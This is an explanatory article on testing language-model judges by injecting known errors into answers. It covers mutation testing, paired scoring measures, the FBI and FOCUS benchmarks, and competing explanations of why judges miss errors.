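# Testing language-model judges with injected errors

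## What model judges do and how injected errors test them

A language-model judge is a language model that assesses another model's output. Developers give it a question and one or more answers, and it returns a score, a preference or a pass-or-fail verdict, often with a written explanation. The practice spread from 2023, when chatbots had begun to write long, open-ended answers that older tests could not grade. A program can check a multiple-choice answer but not a travel essay, and the older automatic metrics, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text, work badly when many different answers would be good. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for using a strong model instead, because people grade such answers slowly and at high cost, while a model can grade thousands and give a reason for each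 score.

Leaderboards use judges' verdicts to rank models. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues warned in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) that poor judges would produce flawed rankings and misguided decisions. Developers also use verdicts in training. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), the company has a language model judge how severe a piece of undesirable behaviour is and lowers the training reward accordingly. If such a judge misses an error, the model being trained is not penalised for it.

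Judges also take part in release checks. Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit in which one model probes the model under test in simulated scenarios and a separate judge model scores its behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model. Based on this audit, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date and reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1. But *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluation pipelines treat the judge's output as ground truth or apply only rough corrections to it.

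### The three judging formats

Zheng and colleagues distinguished three ways to ask a judge for a verdict, and current guides still use them. In single-answer scoring, the judge scores one answer, for instance from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. In reference-guided scoring, it scores an answer using a correct answer for reference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this method for factual questions on which the judge's knowledge may be unreliable.

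Each format has drawbacks. Comparing every model with every other takes 45 pairings for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. Single-answer scoring avoids that growth, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift when developers change the judge model. Pairwise verdicts depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers in both orders, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. Their remedy was to count a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of repeated verdicts on 29 tasks, found that pairwise judges often preferred one answer even when their own average scores for the two showed little difference.

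The format also changes what a test for missed errors measures. A pairwise judge can compare the good and bad versions to find the error, while a judge that scores single answers has to find it without a comparison.

### What agreement with people leaves out

The usual evidence for trusting a judge is that it agrees with human raters. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with them more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But that figure is an average over many kinds of answers, and two answers from different models usually differ in several ways, such as length, tone and completeness, so a judge can side with the human raters for reasons that have little to do with correctness.

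Rare errors hardly affect a judge's average agreement with human raters. If 2% of the answers in a validation set contain a wrong drug dose, a judge that misses all of them loses at most two percentage points of agreement, and nobody looking at the total would notice. If the raters missed the wrong doses too, the judge's agreement doesn't fall.

In the 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. Some of the problems were elementary ones that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. So a judge with more than 80% agreement overall failed 70% of the time on one narrow task. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a high average can still hide failures of this kind. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge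 Reliability Harness*, a RAND Corporation project, wrote that agreement with people on small validation sets gives "limited assurance" about how a judge will respond to realistic changes in its input. In October 2026 Google was still cautioning businesses that judges can miss incorrect or unsafe outputs (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

Injecting an error tests a judge on one kind of error instead of averaging over many. The experimenter takes a good answer, introduces one error, and gives both versions to the judge. The two versions match in length, tone and nearly all their content, so if the judge consistently rates the edited one lower, the edit must be the cause. If the judge rates them the same, it has failed on that kind of error. The experimenter already knows which version is worse, so nobody has to rate them from scratch.

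Using injected errors to test a checker is an older idea than language models. In 1978, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out mutation testing as a way to measure the quality of software tests. A tester makes many copies of a working program, each with one small fault, such as an "or" in place of an "and", and runs the tests on every copy. The tests "kill" one of these mutants if its result differs from the original program's, and the share of mutants killed is the measure of quality. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, by Jia and Harman, explains that the method assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs and that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. Researchers still disagree about how well mutants represent real faults. Testing judges with injected errors also draws on CheckList, a method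 for testing language systems that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They objected that a single accuracy figure doesn't show where a system fails. Some of their tests make a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city's name for another, and others make a change that should push the output in a known direction. For example, adding a phrase like "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make its tone more positive, yet such negative additions raised the score from Google's commercial sentiment model in 34.6% of cases. Harmless edits and injected errors apply the same two kinds of test to judges.

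### Building a test pair

The test starts with a clean answer. If a supposedly clean answer already contains a fault, a judge that flags it is right, but the experimenter will record a false alarm. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, studied judges of AI agents that read patient records and place medical orders. An agent's run counted as clean only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rules. This gave 193 clean runs, but Ghafouri had to script 56 of them, mostly where the agents had produced no suitable run. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, scripted every clean run, using a simulated customer-support desk where a program follows the written procedure exactly.

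The tester then inserts one error of a known type at a known place in each copy. Ghafouri multiplied or divided a drug dose by ten, substituted another patient's record number, or deleted a laboratory check that should have come before an order. If the agent's final answer mentioned the altered dose, Ghafouri changed it there too, so that a judge could not catch the error just by noticing that the two figures differed. When the text is ordinary prose, a language model usually inserts the error. In *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers, two models first had to agree that a type of error fitted the answer (a dosage error needs an answer that mentions medication). Another model then wrote the error in and left the rest of the text alone.

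The experimenter then has to check that the error is real. Mutation testing has the same problem with equivalent mutants, which are copies whose code differs but whose behaviour does not, so no test can detect them. An "error" that does no harm similarly inflates a judge's miss rate. Farrow and colleagues used a program to confirm that each edit stayed within set limits and a model to confirm that the error was present and could plausibly affect care. Twelve clinical reviewers then examined 117 of the pairs, two reviewers to a pair. In 80.3% of these reviews, the reviewer thought the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. So a fair number of the errors were debatable even after the automatic checks, and a judge that let them pass was not clearly wrong. Records of agents at work are harder to edit convincingly. Dev and colleagues accepted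 a model's edits to short answers and essays without changes, but human reviewers had to rewrite messages in 14 of the 16 agent records that the model had tried to make worse.

A judge might also react to any edit, even one that adds no error, so careful studies include harmless edits. Ghafouri made 60 control copies by reordering fields or adding a trailing zero to a number. Dev and colleagues paraphrased answers, lengthened and shortened them, and changed their spacing and indentation. On average, their four judges did worst on the spacing and indentation changes, both for student essays and for responses to harmful requests. With ten samples from each set, the result is only suggestive, but it is reason enough to measure how much verdicts change after harmless edits before crediting a judge with finding errors.

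Finally, the judge assesses each version separately, under the same instructions and with no sign that the other exists. In a pairwise test, the judge has to see both together, and the experimenter should run both orders. Verdicts vary somewhat from run to run. When Ghafouri put a tenth of the cases to the judges again, 93.4% of the verdicts matched. One pair therefore shows very little, and studies need hundreds. The error also has to show up in what the judge reads. If an agent skips a required check and the judge reads only the agent's closing message, which is the same either way, then, as Mohammadi points out, the judge's expected ability to tell the two runs apart is exactly zero.

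### Four measures

Take $N$ pairs, and write $a_i$ for the clean answer in pair $i$ and $a_i^*$ for its faulty copy. Let $F(x)=1$ if the judge flags answer $x$ as faulty and $F(x)=0$ if it does not. The miss rate is the share of faulty copies that the judge fails to flag:

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1-F(a_i^*)\bigr]$$

The false alarm rate is the share of clean answers that it flags:

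$$\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(a_i)$$

Paired discrimination, $\Delta$, is the rate of flags on the faulty copies minus the rate on their clean originals:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[F(a_i^*)-F(a_i)\bigr]=1-\text{miss rate}-\text{false alarm rate}$$

Pairs in which the judge flags both copies or neither add nothing to the sum. The score is therefore the number of pairs in which it flags only the faulty copy minus the number in which it flags only the clean one, all divided by $N$. A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge that flags everything, flags nothing or flags at random gets 0.

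Many judges give a score instead of a flag. For them Farrow and colleagues used the paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the clean answer scores higher, with ties counted as half. With $S(x)$ for the score and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{paired AUROC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(a_i)>S(a_i^*)\bigr]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(a_i)=S(a_i^*)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

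Here 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the judge only gives a pass or fail, the formula reduces to $(1+\Delta)/2$ and adds no information beyond $\Delta$. With finer scores, it detects small drops that a pass mark would hide, but it ignores their size, so a fall from 9 to 8 counts as much as a fall from 9 to 2.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, two judges each assess 100 pairs. Judge A flags 90 of the faulty copies and 60 of the clean answers, while judge B flags 70 of the faulty copies and 5 of the clean answers.

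| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty copies flagged | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Clean answers flagged | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 60% | 5% |
| Paired discrimination | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Paired AUROC (from the flags) | 0.65 | 0.825 |

A's discrimination is less than half of B's, because A flags most answers, faulty or not. A study that reported only miss rates would still rank A well ahead, since it misses a third as many errors as B. The gap matters more in use, where faulty answers are usually a minority. If 50 of 1,000 answers were faulty, A would flag 45 faulty answers and 570 others, so about 7% of its flags would be right. B would flag 35 faulty answers and about 48 others, so about 42% of its flags would be right.

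Real judges can be more lopsided than A. An 8-billion-parameter judge in Mohammadi's study flagged 297 of 300 faulty runs, the lowest miss rate of the five judges tested, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs, and its paired discrimination was −0.01. A 14-billion-parameter judge with the same instructions missed 14% of the faults, flagged none of the clean runs and scored 0.83. Ghafouri's results include a milder case, in which gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of faults with 14% false alarms and Gemma 3 27B caught 85% with 3%. Gemma's discrimination was slightly higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.77, though the margins of error overlap.

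Paired discrimination weighs a miss and a false alarm equally, which may not suit the people using the judge. A hospital with staff to recheck every flag might reasonably prefer judge A, but a company with a few analysts and millions of messages could not. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes one such company, MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools and found that only 0.6% of its judges' flags were correct. The company raised that to 49% by softening the rubrics, choosing a judge model for each task and requiring repeated runs to agree on a failure. To check that the judges had not just stopped flagging things, it also ran them on a synthetic set of egregious failures, and they caught every one.

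## The 2024 FBI study and its 2,400 altered answers

In 2024 Doddapaneni and colleagues used injected errors to test five judges on a wide range of tasks. They made 2,400 altered answers and reported that, on average, the judges missed the drop in quality in over half of cases. They named the benchmark FBI, for finding blind spots with an interpretable checklist, and their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The study covers all three judging formats and includes harmless edits. The average miss rate depends heavily on what counts as a miss, and readers can check it using the appendix, which gives counts for every kind of error.

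### Making the altered answers

The team began with 1,809 English prompts from six public test sets and sorted them by hand into four groups: long-form writing, factual questions, instruction following and reasoning. They sampled 100 prompts for each group, adding prompts from two mathematics benchmarks to fill the reasoning group. They also wrote 200 new prompts for instruction following, because the public sets had too few suited to the errors they planned to inject.

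GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the clean answers. The team checked a random quarter of them and found most correct. They argued that the clean answers did not need to be perfect, since the test only measures whether adding an error lowers an answer's score. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the faulty copies, following separate instructions for each kind of error and explaining its changes.

The model did not always follow those instructions. It sometimes made the wrong kind of change or described an error that it had not put into the text. So 17 graduate students compared the altered answers with the originals, using a tool that highlighted the differences. They accepted an alteration as an error only if they thought it should lose the answer points, and they repaired copies that lacked the intended error. Doddapaneni and colleagues do not report how often two students agreed, so it is hard to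 know how many of the errors were debatable.

The result was 1,884 faulty answers with errors of 22 kinds:

| Ability | Kinds of error | Faulty answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | grammar, spelling, consistency, chronology, coherence, comprehensiveness | 528 | "Toxicity" becomes "Tocixity" |
| Factual | similar but wrong fact, wrong name, added falsehood, wrong number, reversed fact, missing fact | 483 | 1987 becomes 1887 |
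| Instruction following | doing less than asked, doing more, ignoring the format, ignoring the sequence, wrong assumptions | 379 | a poem leaves out a word that the prompt required |
| Reasoning | calculation, miscopied number, wrong final answer, wrong units, wrong formula | 494 | πr² becomes 2πr |

(The poem is an illustration based on one of the study's prompts.)

The other 516 altered answers were harmless edits of two kinds. Some were attempted errors that the students decided should not lower the score. The rest were paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had instructions to keep every fact and detail, and people checked a sample of these. Neither kind is as clean a control as reordering the fields in a record, because a failed attempt at an error may still leave the answer slightly worse, and a paraphrase changes far more words than most of the injected errors.

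### GPT-4-Turbo's results

GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge. In single-answer scoring, it missed an error if the faulty copy scored no lower than the clean answer. In pairwise comparison, it missed the error unless it chose the clean answer in both orders. In reference-guided scoring, it was given the clean answer as the reference and missed the error if it gave the faulty copy full marks.

The team tried several prompts within each format. In the simplest, they asked only for a score or a verdict, and in the next they also asked for an explanation. Other prompts included a rubric (a list of rules in the pairwise version), one quality to assess, or both. For example, for factual questions that quality was whether the answer contained made-up content.

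The table shows the percentage of errors GPT-4-Turbo missed, except in the last column, which shows the percentage of harmless edits it treated as harmless. It did this by leaving the score unchanged, rating the two answers equally good or, when given a reference answer, awarding full marks.

| Prompt | Writing | Factual | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
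| *Single-answer scoring* | | | | | |
| Score only | 73 | 67 | 71 | 22 | 83 |
| With explanation | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
| Rubric | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 96 |
| Named quality | 83 | 74 | 75 | 38 | 96 |
| Named quality and rubric | 86 | 76 | 77 | 37 | 97 |
| *Pairwise comparison* | | | | | |
| Verdict only | 73 | 52 | 83 | 36 | 93 |
| With explanation | 77 | 46 | 67 | 35 | 74 |
| Rules | 75 | 63 | 68 | 41 | 74 |
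| Named quality | 64 | 44 | 59 | 27 | 71 |
| Named quality and rules | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 72 |
| *Reference-guided scoring* | | | | | |
| With explanation | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 63 |

(For reasoning errors with a named quality, the paper prints 43% in single-answer scoring, but its own counts, 186 of 494, give 38%.)

GPT-4-Turbo found reasoning errors much more often than the other three types. Giving it a rubric or naming a quality to judge made it miss more errors when it scored single answers, but naming a quality made it miss fewer when it compared pairs. A reference answer helped it with all four types, though it still gave full marks to almost half of the answers that broke an instruction.

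These averages cover very different kinds of error. With the plain prompt and an explanation, GPT-4-Turbo missed 10% of the answers that had lost coherence, 75% of those with events or steps out of order, and 80% of those with spelling errors. It missed 46% of facts turned into their opposites and 64% of deleted facts. A judge asked about overall quality could reasonably overlook a few misspelt words in a long and otherwise good answer, but missing a reversed fact is a much clearer failure.

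In the pairwise comparisons, missing an error seldom meant preferring the faulty answer. When given a named quality and rules to judge by, GPT-4-Turbo missed 911 errors. In 458 of those cases, its verdict changed or became inconsistent when the answers swapped places, and in 382 it called both answers good. It chose the faulty answer in both orders only 71 times, and 65 of those involved one kind of error, wrong assumptions about what the user wanted.

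That category has only 81 pairs, and GPT-4-Turbo consistently preferred the answer that the students had marked as worse in 80% of them. Perhaps the added assumptions made the answers look more specific and helpful. The judges also disagreed sharply. With the clean answer as a reference, GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 50 of the 81 faulty answers, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave full marks to none and scored 48 of them below 8 out of 10. When a judge prefers the "faulty" version this often, the experimenters may have injected something that many readers wouldn't call an error.

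### The three-point scale

GPT-4-Turbo's miss rate for writing errors rose from 57% to 85% with rubrics, but this may be partly because the rubric prompts also used a different scale. They asked for a score from 1 to 3, which can easily hide a small drop in quality. Suppose a judge would give a clean answer 9 out of 10 and its faulty copy 8. On a three-point scale both would probably get a 3, and the study would record a miss even though the judge had detected the error.

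Doddapaneni and colleagues do not state the scale for the plain prompt. It was probably a ten-point scale, because their reference-guided prompt has a top score of 10 and they adapted their prompts from earlier work, including that of Zheng and colleagues. If so, the comparison changed both the rubric and the scale, so it cannot separate their effects.

The team reran the two rubric prompts with a scale from 1 to 5 and says this slightly improved the results. That supports the idea that the scale mattered, but it doesn't show how much, because five points is still coarse and the team did not run the plain prompt on a three-point scale for comparison.

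### What the harmless edits change

GPT-4-Turbo changed its score for 29% of harmless edits with the plain prompt and an explanation, but for only 4% with the rubric. So the rubric prompt made the judge less likely to change its score whether or not an edit introduced an error, as one would expect from a coarser scale.

A rough version of paired discrimination takes both effects into account: the share of errors that cost points minus the share of harmless edits that did. It is only rough, because the harmless edits are not the clean originals of the faulty answers and the mix of tasks may differ. Pooling the study's counts across the four abilities gives these figures:

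| Judge and prompt | Errors that cost points | Harmless edits that cost points | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, score only | 42% | 17% | 25 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with explanation | 52% | 29% | 23 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, rubric | 33% | 4% | 29 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, named quality and rubric | 31% | 3% | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with explanation | 43% | 29% | 14 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, reference | 79% | 37% | 42 |
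| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reference | 87% | 67% | 20 |
| Llama-3-70B, reference | 97% | 87% | 10 |
| Prometheus 2, reference | 56% | 62% | −6 |

On this measure, the rubric prompts do slightly better than the plain ones. A judge that misses two-thirds of errors is still poor, but the study gives no good reason to think that the rubric made GPT-4-Turbo worse at telling faulty answers from sound ones.

With a reference answer, Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, appeared to beat every other judge by a wide margin. It missed 3% of writing errors, 1% of factual errors and 5% of errors in each of the other two groups. But when Doddapaneni and colleagues read some of its verdicts, they found that it rarely gave full marks even to excellent answers. Any score below full marks counted as catching the error, so a judge could get an almost perfect result by never awarding a 10. The researchers then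 tested Llama-3-70B on the harmless edits, and it gave full marks to only 13% of them.

If a score of 9 also counted as a miss, Llama-3-70B would lose its lead: it would have missed 48% of the errors, compared with 43% for GPT-4-Turbo and 41% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This stricter count isn't necessarily better, since a 9 may be a fair score for an answer with one spelling mistake. But a ranking that depends on the difference between 9 and 10 is weak evidence of which judge finds more errors.

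Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to evaluate other models' answers, did worst of the four. It gave full marks to 44% of the faulty answers but only 38% of the answers with harmless edits.

Without a reference, GPT-4-Turbo did best. With the plain prompt and an explanation, it missed 48% of all errors, compared with 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 69% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 76% for Llama-3-70B. The team tested Claude with only this prompt because it was expensive to run. The Llama figure comes from the raw counts because the percentages in the appendix are wrong. Some exceed 100%, apparently because the calculation subtracted unusable replies twice. In pairwise comparisons where the prompt named a quality and gave rules, GPT-4-Turbo missed 50%, Gemini 59% and Llama 69%.

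### Did the judges miss over half of the errors?

Doddapaneni and colleagues wrote that even the best models and strategies missed over 50% of errors on average. They do not explain how they calculated the average, and their counts do not support the claim for the best setups. GPT-4-Turbo missed 48% of errors with the plain prompt and an explanation, 48% in pairwise comparison with a named quality, and 21% with a reference. Its average miss rate across all eleven prompts in the results table was about 55%, so the claim describes a typical prompt in the study. The weaker judges did worse than GPT-4-Turbo on most of the prompts given to both.

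Averaging across the three formats is questionable because each format counts a miss differently. A judge that ignored what it read and answered at random would have a different miss rate in each. In pairwise comparison, if it had to pick a winner each time, it would choose the clean answer in both orders a quarter of the time, for a miss rate of 75%. In single-answer scoring from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, it would score the faulty copy lower 45% of the time, for a miss rate of 55%. With a reference answer, it would give the faulty copy full marks one time in ten, for a miss rate of only 10%.

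The fall from 48% with the plain prompt to 21% with a reference therefore overstates how much the reference helped real judges. Part of the drop comes from the easier test, in which a judge is counted as catching an error if it withholds a single point. The reference probably did help, since GPT-4-Turbo's difference in the table above rose from 23 to 42 points when it had one. But the faulty copy was made from that same reference, so much of the task was spotting the differences between two nearly identical texts.

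The overall rate also depends on the mix of errors. GPT-4-Turbo's 48% combines 25% for reasoning errors with well over 50% for the other three groups, so a benchmark with more arithmetic errors and fewer spelling errors would have produced a lower number. The mix was not chosen to match how often models make these mistakes in practice.

Even after these corrections, the judges did badly. GPT-4-Turbo did not lower its score for nearly half of the answers in which a fact had been changed to its opposite. When its score did not reflect an error, its explanation seldom mentioned the error either. All five judges are models from 2024 or earlier, so their miss rates should not be read as estimates for current models.

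### The 2026 extension to images

Two members of the FBI team, Mohammed Safi Ur Rahman Khan and Mitesh Khapra, later applied the same design to judges that can see images. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on text answers to questions about images and on images that a model had generated from written prompts. Its benchmark, FOCUS, has 4,089 altered outputs, of which 992 are harmless edits.

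The 600 image questions and 750 image-generation prompts came from existing benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the clean text answers and then inserted errors into them. For the pictures, it wrote an instruction for each error, and another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, edited the clean picture to match. Human reviewers then compared each altered output with its original, as in FBI. In one example, the altered answer about a photograph of a fruit stall calls the strawberries raspberries. Other errors included a misspelt word on a shop sign and shadows pointing towards the light.

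The judges were four strong models of early 2026, all on their highest reasoning setting: Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. With a plain prompt and no reference, they missed 32% to 44% of the errors in text answers and 46% to 55% of those in generated images. They had particular trouble spotting violations of physics and common sense in the images. The tasks and errors differ from those used in 2024, so these rates cannot be used to tell whether judges have improved since then.

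The averages for the four judges, in percent, are as follows, with misses and accepted edits counted as in FBI.

| Prompt | Text answers: errors missed | Text answers: harmless edits accepted | Images: errors missed | Images: harmless edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, plain | 40 | 46 | 52 | 62 |
| Single answer, rubric | 42 | 46 | 52 | 63 |
| Single answer, named qualities | 28 | 33 | 39 | 49 |
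| Pairwise, plain | 16 | 15 | 33 | 28 |
| Pairwise, named qualities | 14 | 15 | 23 | 14 |
| Reference | 19 | 23 | 27 | 34 |

Khan and colleagues concluded that pairwise comparison with named qualities is the most reliable method, whereas reference-guided scoring had done best in FBI. But both rankings have the same weakness, because misses are counted differently in each format.

The advantage of naming qualities in single-answer scoring may also come partly from how missed errors were counted. A judge with this prompt scores each quality, such as accuracy or completeness, separately, and it was counted as missing an error only if every relevant score stayed the same. More scores mean more chances for one to change. The judges missed fewer errors with this prompt, but they also accepted fewer harmless edits, by a similar margin.

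Khan and colleagues reran the most structured prompts at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Higher settings helped judges score text answers, but the medium setting worked best for scoring images, and judges generally did worse at pairwise comparison with more reasoning.

The team also tested whether the reference-guided results depended on giving the judge the same original answer that had been altered to make the faulty copy. They generated new correct references that differed from the originals in wording or, for images, in appearance. Gemini's miss rate for text answers rose from 15% to 19% and Qwen's from 22% to 23%. For images, both judges missed fewer errors with the new references, and Qwen's rate fell from 28% to 17%. This may be partly because the judges were stricter with any image that didn't look like the reference. The team did not report how the new references affected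 harmless edits.

In plain scoring of text answers, the judges changed their scores for 60% of the errors and 54% of the harmless edits. This small gap raises a larger doubt about all of these results, because many of the apparent catches may have been ordinary variation or a reaction to any change at all. Some of the edits may not have been entirely harmless, since they began as attempts to inject an error, but the reviewers had decided that they should not lower the score.

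The same problem is worse in pairwise comparison. With named qualities, the judges chose the clean text answer over the faulty one 86% of the time, yet they treated a clean answer and its harmless edit as equally good only 15% of the time. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this instability and suggest that judges tend to pick a winner even when there isn't one. How much this matters depends on which answer the judges picked, but the published rates combine the two choices. If the judges chose the edited version about as often as the original, their 86% success on real errors is still impressive. If they nearly always chose the original, they may have been reacting to signs of editing, and the 86% would be weak evidence that they can find errors.

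## Four explanations of why judges miss injected errors

When a judge gives a clean answer and its faulty copy the same score, it may be a poor grader. But its instructions may have been vague, or it may have lacked the knowledge or evidence to spot the error. The test itself may also be flawed, for example because the inserted "error" doesn't make the answer worse. Researchers have argued for all four explanations, and the remedy depends on which is right. If the instructions were vague, developers should write better rubrics, but a better rubric won't help a judge that lacks the information to tell that a date is wrong.

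### Judges are unreliable graders

Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded from the misses in FBI that language models were "far from being reliable evaluators" and urged caution in using them. Their case rests on how easy the test should have been, since people had screened the errors and many were as basic as misspelt words and wrong sums. No prompt worked well for every kind of error, and in some cases a judge described the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged. It is hard to trust judges to catch unknown errors if they miss ones inserted on purpose.

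The people who screened the errors could spot them more easily because they could compare both versions. But judges also look lenient on answers that nobody has altered. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), researchers had 12 models rate single answers without a reference. The scores varied between runs and bunched near the top of the scale. Bunching alone could cause misses, because one error is unlikely to lower a high score that almost every decent answer gets. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60–65% of the mistakes made by the best three, though that share depends partly on how many wrong answers they saw. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study based on a Polish legal qualifying exam, a model's grades differed substantially from those of human examiners.

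On this view, people who use a judge's scores don't need to know why it misses errors. Whether the judge was careless or badly instructed, the leaderboard based on its scores is wrong, and someone has to check its verdicts. But "unreliable" is a weak explanation because it doesn't explain why GPT-4-Turbo caught reasoning errors much more often than other kinds.

### The instructions set the standard

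In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue that judges miss injected errors because of their instructions. The rubric contains the standard, and the judge mostly applies it. They attribute leniency to "the empty rubric" and reject the common assumption that it is a property of the judge model.

Without a rubric, a judge has no instructions on whether a misspelt word or a missing detail matters, and it may reasonably treat either as unimportant. Passing an answer with such an error therefore doesn't show that the judge can't detect it. Asgari and colleagues had judges assess security reports on simulated cloud systems, and without a rubric one judge passed every report that left out a serious problem. The same judge caught all of these reports when given six checks written for each system, although whoever wrote the checks knew which problems to look for.

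One explanation is that a judge can have a very high miss rate because it did what the experimenters asked. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), researchers deleted a required calculation from worked solutions, and judges passed 78–99% of them. The researchers call passing these solutions defensible when a reader can infer the missing step, because they had asked the judges whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step.

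If the standard comes from the rubric, different judges given the same rubric should reach similar verdicts. Asgari and colleagues found differences of only a few percentage points between judges in most conditions, but all three judges were Claude models. FBI reports higher miss rates with rubrics, but this is weak evidence against this view because those prompts also used a three-point scale.

### Judges miss what they cannot work out or look up

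A judge can catch a drug dose that is ten times too high only if it has learned the usual dose, can calculate it, or can find it in the patient's record. Otherwise, telling it to be strict will only make it flag correct doses as well.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of a natural error. A user asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant found three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. The reply was fluent and suitably cautious, so nothing in it revealed the error. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply.

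Kumar and colleagues connect this to a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. Let $E$ be whether the answer is faulty, $X$ the text that the judge reads and $V$ its verdict. Write $I(A;B)$ for the amount of information that $A$ carries about $B$. Since the judge can learn about $E$ only through $X$,

$$I(E;V)\le I(E;X).$$

A judge's verdict cannot carry more information about the error than the text it read, however well the judge reasons. A judge with good background knowledge may come close to that limit, but one without it will fall short. Mohammadi's skipped check leaves the agent's closing message unchanged, so a judge that reads only that message has no information about the error.

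If evidence is the limit, showing a judge the source should help more than replacing the judge. On one test set, the best of Kumar and colleagues' three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.587 without the source text, and the worst had 0.775 with it. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed, so 0.5 is chance.)

### Is checking easier than solving?

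A judge might need less knowledge than the model whose answer it grades, because checking a solution can be easier than finding one. For example, a player may have to try many possibilities to solve a hard Sudoku, but can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits in its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes.

Computer scientists similarly distinguish two classes of problem. A computer can solve any problem in P in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly if it has suitable evidence, called a certificate. Sudoku on grids of any size is in NP, with the completed grid as the certificate, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every grid. Most computer scientists think that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

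Injected errors seem especially easy for a checker to catch. A solver has to get every step right, but a checker can reject an answer after finding one wrong step. For example, it can detect the error in "2 + 3 = 6" without being able to solve the rest of the problem.

The evidence from difficult mathematics is encouraging but weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions and then check their own steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the paper suggests that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. But if 70 of 100 steps are correct, a checker that approves all 100 will be right about 70 of them, the same score as the solver. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than approving everything.

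The main reply to the argument is that a checker without an answer key often has to solve the problem too. If an answer dates a treaty to 1887 instead of 1987, the checker can't tell from the date alone that it is wrong. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Filtering out answers that a model judged wrong helped more with logic puzzles, Sudoku and mathematics than with questions that depended on knowledge. They argue that checking an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

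Omissions cause a similar difficulty, because the judge has to work out what should have been there. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models found a missing step harder to detect than a contradiction or an invented claim. Software testers call the general difficulty the test oracle problem. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) explains that many programs have no easy, mechanical check on their output, so the only way to check it is to do the work again.

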